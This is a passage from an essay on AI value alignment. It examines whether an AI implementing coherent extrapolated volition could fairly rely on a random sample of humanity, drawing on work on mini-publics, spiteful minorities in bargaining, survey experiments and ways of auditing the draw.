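The models also made members of each group too similar. When asked the same question 100 times, GPT-4 tended to give only about three of the five broad kinds of answer the researchers distinguished. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this, because the model started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

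The researchers ran these models in the summer of 2023, and current models are far more capable. But later models showed the same lack of variety in the tests with Korean profiles and digital twins. An AI with detailed data about each person wouldn't have to rely on labels, but it would probably have the least data about people who write little online, such as members of mainly oral cultures.

### People who want others harmed

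A small group's influence can also be dangerous, if what the group wants is for others to suffer. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an argument against one version of Bostrom's parliament. In that version, the delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Count Heaven as 1, an empty future as 0 and Hell as −100. If everyone else would create Heaven for all, the lottery is worth the following to an ordinary person:

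0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

For the 99%, the dictator lottery is slightly worse than an empty future, so they would give up every resource to the 1% in return for not being harmed. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

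Spiteful people make up the same share of a random panel, on average, as of humanity. Sampling therefore leaves the average threat unchanged, but it affects how often there are enough of them to take everything. With these values, they must make up at least one in 101 of the panel's members, which is ten people in a panel of 1,000 and one in a panel of 50.

| Spiteful share of humanity | Could they take everything if everyone took part? | Chance in a panel of 1,000 | Chance in a panel of 50 |
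|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No | almost zero | 5% |
| 0.5% | No | 3% | 22% |
| 1% | Yes | 54% | 39% |
| 2% | Yes | over 99% | 64% |

Sampling therefore raises the risk when spiteful people are too rare to control an extrapolation of all humanity, and lowers it when they are common enough to do so. A panel of 1,000 changes the risk much less than a panel of 50, except when spiteful people's share of humanity is close to the threshold for control.

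Sampling gives the most protection against people who are very rare and want something extremely harmful. If one person in a million wanted a Hell ten million times as bad as Heaven is good, they could impose their terms on all of humanity. A random sample of 1,000 people would include none of them 99.9% of the time, and it would exclude a harmless religious community of the same size just as often. If one were included, that person would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming dictator.

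Reserved places could greatly increase the danger. If the builders unknowingly reserved 50 of 1,000 places for a spiteful group that makes up 0.1% of humanity, its chance of winning the lottery would rise from 0.1% to 5%. To prevent this, the lottery would have to use the same corrective weights as the vote.

Counting points doesn't give spiteful people this kind of power. If 1% of people spend all 100 points on creating Hell and everyone else spends two points against it, the 1% lose by 198 to 100. They could still block plans that others barely care about, but not a plan to feed the starving. The danger comes mainly from the rule for what happens when bargaining fails, so the builders can reduce it more by changing that rule than by changing the sample. If the AI did nothing when people failed to agree, spiteful people couldn't threaten anyone with Hell. But people who are satisfied with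 the present would then have more bargaining power, because they could hold out for a better deal while a starving person would accept almost any.

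## Whether those left out have reason to accept the result

Even if a sample of 1,000 people might give an accurate estimate of what humanity would want, the other 8.2 billion could still ask why they should accept a result they weren't consulted about. Political philosophers argue about whether people outside an assembly have good reason to accept its decisions, while survey experiments measure whether they do.

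### An equal chance of selection

Defenders of lotteries argue that giving everyone the same chance of selection treats everyone as equals. In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing elected legislatures with assemblies of about 300 citizens chosen by lot, each responsible for one area of policy. He argued that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, which lets wealthy interests capture them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people with ambition, money and connections, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance at power.

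Claudio López-Guerra's *The Enfranchisement Lottery* (2011) describes the scheme that comes closest to giving a sample authority over everyone else. A lottery excludes almost everyone from voting in an election, and the few who remain prepare together before they vote. He argued that a fair draw need not wrong the people it excludes.

A lottery gives each person the same expected weight as full inclusion would, but a smaller chance of changing the result. Suppose all votes are independent and equally likely to go either way. If everyone counts, one woman's vote has about a 1 in 113,000 chance of deciding the outcome. If only a random 1,000 people count, her chance is about 1 in 325 million. She still loses very little, because her chance of getting the outcome she wants falls from 50.0004% to almost exactly 50%.

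The fairness of a lottery also depends on whether it is needed. A hospital with one kidney and two equally deserving patients can toss a coin because it can't divide the kidney. An AI may likewise have too little computation to model everybody in detail, but its goal can still be defined to cover everyone. A fair draw can therefore justify modelling only 1,000 people, but not acting only on what those 1,000 want. López-Guerra had a reason to limit the electorate itself, since living voters need time and money to become well informed.

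Lotteries also seem fairer when people can expect a turn. In a small town, most residents might eventually serve on an assembly. But if an AI drew 1,000 new people every year for 80 years, it would include about one person in 100,000.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes giving such assemblies binding power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that this would require everyone else to defer blindly. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020), a reply to her critics, explains that deference is politically blind if a person has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would have made herself after considering the relevant information. A voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about a technical issue and follows a group that shares her aims does not.

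Lafont thinks free consent does not solve the problem. She compares it to citizens authorising a dictator to decide everything while keeping the right to dismiss him later. It is also not enough for an assembly to be likely to be correct. Scientists can ignore discredited opinions to find the truth faster, but lawmakers also coerce people and owe them reasons, just as a mother who is sure her son is wrong to text while driving should still answer his arguments.

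Lafont thinks a random assembly fails her test whenever its members disagree, because an outsider has no more reason to believe that the majority shares her values than that the minority does. This seems too strong. If 65% of a large random panel supports a proposal after deliberation, about 65% of outsiders would probably have done the same. An outsider who knows nothing else about her own likely view therefore has some reason to side with the majority. The political theorist Robert Goodin makes a similar argument. He imagines a citizen who defers to majorities because a mathematical proof has convinced her that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly.

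But 65% is an average, and a woman may belong to a religious community in which only 20% would come to support the proposal. She would then learn little from the average. If an AI had sampled enough members of such communities, it could publish separate estimates for them. She could learn from her community's estimate how likely she was to agree, but it would give her no reason to accept a decision she would probably reject.

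Lafont's other argument is harder to answer with statistics. She argues that to make a decision her own, a person has to fit it into the rest of what she believes: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." Her example is a decision to allow gene editing of human embryos, a practice that Ana and Ben opposed for different reasons. People might allow it because they think it is harmless, or because they think its benefits outweigh its risks, and each reason has different consequences for their other beliefs. If Ana hears only that she would agree after reflection, she doesn't learn which reason would persuade her, and that doesn't help her fit the decision into her other beliefs.

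Her definition of blind deference is close to the definition of extrapolated volition, since both are about what a person would decide if she knew more. If the AI predicted this correctly, people would have some reason to expect decisions they would endorse. But CEV can also change a person's values, and at long distance the person couldn't follow the explanation even if the AI gave it. The result might match her extrapolated volition perfectly, yet she would be unable to adopt it as her own view.

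### Trust with some checking

Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, reply that nobody can study every issue and that mini-publics can give people trustworthy signals. They propose "semi-blind deference", in which how much a person checks a recommendation depends on the kind of issue, how strongly she already feels about it, whether the recommendation agrees with her view, and how united the panel was. If 70% of a panel supports the view she already leaned towards, she can accept the recommendation without looking further. If 70% opposes her view, she should look at other sources and at the panel's reasons.

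Lafont accepts this because the person is still making up her own mind, but she objects when people with no opinion vote as the panel's majority did. In her example, such voters raise support from 65% to 80%, which makes a disputed policy look widely popular. Support rises that much if about 43% of voters copy the panel's majority and the rest divide as the panel did.

Bächtiger and Goldberg consider mini-publics especially useful for technically complex issues with long-term effects, and many of CEV's questions would be of this kind. But a voter who doubts a panel's advice on healthcare can check it with doctors, newspapers or a political party. If an AI tells her what she would want after fifty years of reflection, she has no independent source to check that against. The nearest equivalent would be a second extrapolation by a separate team.

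Other defenders of binding mini-publics say that the members remain ordinary people who soon go home and live under their own decisions. In the French citizens' convention on climate, 65% of the members said they did not speak only for themselves. The defenders' argument is weaker for extrapolated people, who may have changed far more than anyone does over a few weekends and who never go home to live under the result. But extrapolated people are more accountable in another way, because an AI could let anyone question them about their reasons without limit.

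### What simulating everyone would add

No living person would consent, argue or vote even if the AI fully extrapolated all 8.2 billion. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list six things that make democracy valuable, which help to separate what full extrapolation would add from what it would still leave out:

- Equality means that everyone has the same standing in decisions.
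- Authorisation means that people control those who act for them and can hold them to account.
- Participation gives people a chance to practise civic virtue.
- Conciliation gives losers a reason to accept defeat and helps opponents find compromises.
- Transformation lets people change their preferences by dealing with those who disagree.
- Collective intelligence draws on what many people know.

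Extrapolating everyone would mainly improve equality. The AI would find every small minority, and nobody could suspect the builders of rigging the sample. The AI could also tell each person whether her extrapolated self supported a decision, and at what point that self stopped agreeing with her. She could then check whether the AI had at least described her present beliefs correctly. For the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18, most of whom can't vote anywhere, being included might be the only individual attention they received.

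Being modelled by an AI would do little for authorisation or participation, because the person modelled has done nothing herself. Lazar and Manuali make this point about language models that stand in for voters, and add that people gain something from meeting their opponents and changing their minds as a result. The extrapolated versions of two opponents might come to respect each other over fifty years, but the living people would never have met, and either might still regard the other's victory as a disaster.

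Including everyone also has a drawback that sampling mostly avoids. To extrapolate everyone, the AI needs detailed information about everyone, including people who object to being modelled. It could leave those people out of a sample, but it can't include everybody without overriding their refusal. So if the definition covers all of humanity either way, replacing a good sample with a full computation makes less difference to legitimacy than giving living people a real say would.

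Lazar and Manuali also ask why someone who loses should accept a verdict from a language model. In an ordinary vote, she can see how the ballots produced the result. With a language model, she can't inspect the decision, running it again may give a different answer, and she can't rule out that somebody manipulated it. They conclude that such models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. An AI carrying out CEV could answer part of this objection by using the models only to find each person's wishes and adding these up by a simple published rule. The loser could check the addition, but she would still have to trust that the AI had found each person's wishes correctly.

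### Do people accept mini-publics?

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland to judge imaginary political decisions. They randomly varied whether a mini-public gave advice, whether the final decision followed it, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. They always set the outcome against what the respondent wanted, because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made.

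Respondents thought the process fairer, and were more willing to accept the result, if a mini-public had taken part. But this benefit largely disappeared when the final decision went against its advice. It made no difference whether voters or politicians overruled the mini-public, although Germann and colleagues had expected less damage if voters did. A referendum by itself considerably increased perceived legitimacy. The benefit from mini-publics was mostly among people with little trust in politics.

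Another Irish experiment, with 1,308 people, varied how closely the mini-public resembled the public. The decision was whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, and again it went against every participant's view. Compared with a decision by parliament alone, a mini-public that closely mirrored the population increased perceived fairness by about 60% of a standard deviation. The increase was only about half as large if the mini-public had five percentage points too many graduates or people from the other side of the argument. With 20 points too many people from the other side, there was no increase.

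Size matters partly because small panels are more often unbalanced by chance. If the public is evenly split, one side will hold at least 55% of the seats on a random panel of 100 about 37% of the time. With a random panel of 1,000, this happens less than once in 500 draws. Refusals to take part can also unbalance a panel of any size.

People also care who is on the panel. Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien of a mini-public on Northern Ireland's constitutional future. People were more likely to accept its outcome if they thought its members were like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked the outcome. They wanted members who shared the trait relevant to the issue, but also members from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as evidence that people don't regard every ordinary citizen as their representative. In a survey experiment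 in Luxembourg, people who had been neutral or hostile towards mini-publics became more willing to accept the outcome of one after learning that the panel fairly represented groups like theirs.

An experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice. Decisions seemed more legitimate when an assembly had advised on them than when there was no outside advice, but experts and written consultations helped more. Opinion polling was the only source that made decisions seem less legitimate. If people saw an extrapolated sample as a kind of poll, its accuracy might do little to win their trust.

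These experiments concern imaginary decisions by familiar governments, with living people on the panels. They don't measure how the public would respond to an AI that reported what simulated people wanted after decades of reflection. Lafont also points out that public opinion can't settle whether a procedure is legitimate, since people may accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one.

### Attempts to consult the world

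In the Global Assembly of 2021, 100 people from around the world met online to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. The organisers drew locations at random, giving densely populated places a higher chance, and local groups then approached people nearby. The organisers held a second lottery among these candidates so that the group would roughly match humanity on traits such as sex, age and education. Each member stood for about 79 million people. The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but governments had no duty to act on it. The organisers later planned a standing assembly linked to the 2025 conference in Brazil.

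Many people have refused invitations to national assemblies. In Belgium's G1000, 3% of those invited agreed to attend, and 70% of the people selected turned up. In the Dutch Civic Forum, the figures were 8% and 52%. An extrapolated participant doesn't have to attend, but the living person must first agree to provide information about herself. Approaching people in person may help to reach those who would ignore a letter.

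Technology companies have consulted larger groups. Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University on deliberative polls that it calls community forums. In 2022 they asked more than 6,000 people from 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 they asked 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subjects and kept the final decision.

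Anthropic, an AI developer, asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using Polis. The participants matched the adult population on traits such as age, income and region. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. It later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its public models. In 2025 its competitor OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from several countries to rank chatbot answers and compared their choices with its written rules. It changed some of the rules people disagreed with and left others as they were.

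Samples of about a thousand people from several countries are therefore practical, but the participants in these consultations only gave advice. Governments can also use such advice selectively, as companies do. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of the climate convention's recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that agreement in experiments on AI rules would survive a serious political conflict, because the participants discuss matters that barely affect them. Some critics dismiss company consultations as "democracy-washing". CEV would affect everyone's future, so opponents would have much stronger reasons to dispute the recruitment, the questions and the result.

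### Checks on the draw and the result

| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Public lottery | Nobody steered the draw | Whether the extrapolation is sound |
| Published method with spot checks | The AI ran the program its builders announced | Whether the program is right about people |
| Repeated samples | The result doesn't depend on who was drawn | Errors that all the samples share |
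| Worldwide vote | Most voters accept the result now | Whether they understand it, and what non-voters want |

For the lottery, the builders need a random seed that nobody controls. Several rival governments and organisations could each choose a secret number and publish a fingerprint of it. Once all the fingerprints are public, they reveal the numbers and add them up, and the total determines the seed. If even one of them chose its number at random and kept it secret, the others couldn't predict or steer the result. The last one to reveal its number could still refuse if it disliked the outcome, so the participants would need a way to recover a missing number, such as giving each other encrypted pieces of their numbers beforehand.

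Publishing the method helps with Lazar and Manuali's worry that nobody could reproduce the result. The builders could record the seed for every extrapolation, so that an outside team could rerun it and get the same answer. If somebody had altered 100 of 1,000 results, rerunning 30 random extrapolations would reveal at least one alteration 96% of the time, using about a tenth of the computation used to train Grok 4. If only ten were altered, the check would usually miss them, but ten results can change a percentage by at most one point. Rerunning individual extrapolations checks only the answers people give before they meet the rest of the panel. To check what they decide together, the team would have to rerun whole panels.

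Konya and colleagues want a "universally legitimate" record of humanity's will to be an open public good. Openness would help outsiders find mistakes, but publishing complete records would expose the private lives of the people sampled. The builders could release the code and totals publicly and let independent auditors examine individual records under strict rules.

### A vote by everyone

A worldwide vote would let living people authorise the result, which simulation can't do, but it would be slow. India's 2024 general election took about six weeks for 642 million voters, roughly a ninth of the world's adults. Humanity couldn't vote on a million separate questions but might vote on a few permanent ones, such as whether to adopt the successor to CEV's first process. Konya and colleagues suggest that systems affecting only some people should follow those people's wishes, which would let smaller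 groups vote on local matters.

Voters would need an explanation they could use. In Oregon, a small random panel studies a ballot proposal and writes a short statement of the arguments for all voters to read. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Deliberation*, tested whether such a statement could influence people who had not taken part in the deliberation. An AI's sample could produce similar statements, including the strongest objections. This would fit Lafont's preference for using mini-publics to help everyone else decide.

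The result might still fail a vote for poor reasons. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a citizens' assembly's plan for a new electoral system, but the plan needed 60%. Voters might also reject a good extrapolated result because they can't yet see why they would want it. Asking extrapolated people to vote would avoid this, but the AI would have to extrapolate everyone. A vote by living people therefore works best for results extrapolated a short or medium distance, where an explanation can persuade them. If nobody can explain a result to the people who would live under it, the AI has a good reason to wait.

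A majority vote doesn't protect a minority from mistreatment. Lafont argues that majorities can't legitimately settle fundamental rights just by outvoting people, and that anyone should be able to demand reasons and reopen the question. A person who loses in court at least receives a reasoned judgment that she can challenge later.

CEV could have a similar right of appeal. Anyone who thought the sample had missed people like her could ask the AI to extrapolate her too and to explain publicly how it had dealt with her objection. If one person in a million appealed, the AI would have to extrapolate 8,200 more people, which would take about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. If one in a thousand did, extrapolating them all would take a thousand times as many, so the AI would have to pick a random selection of appeals to examine. It should use appeals to discover arguments and overlooked groups, but it shouldn't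 give those who appeal extra votes, because they may differ greatly from people who don't. Young children and people who have never heard of the project can't appeal, so someone would have to appeal for them, as a guardian does in court.
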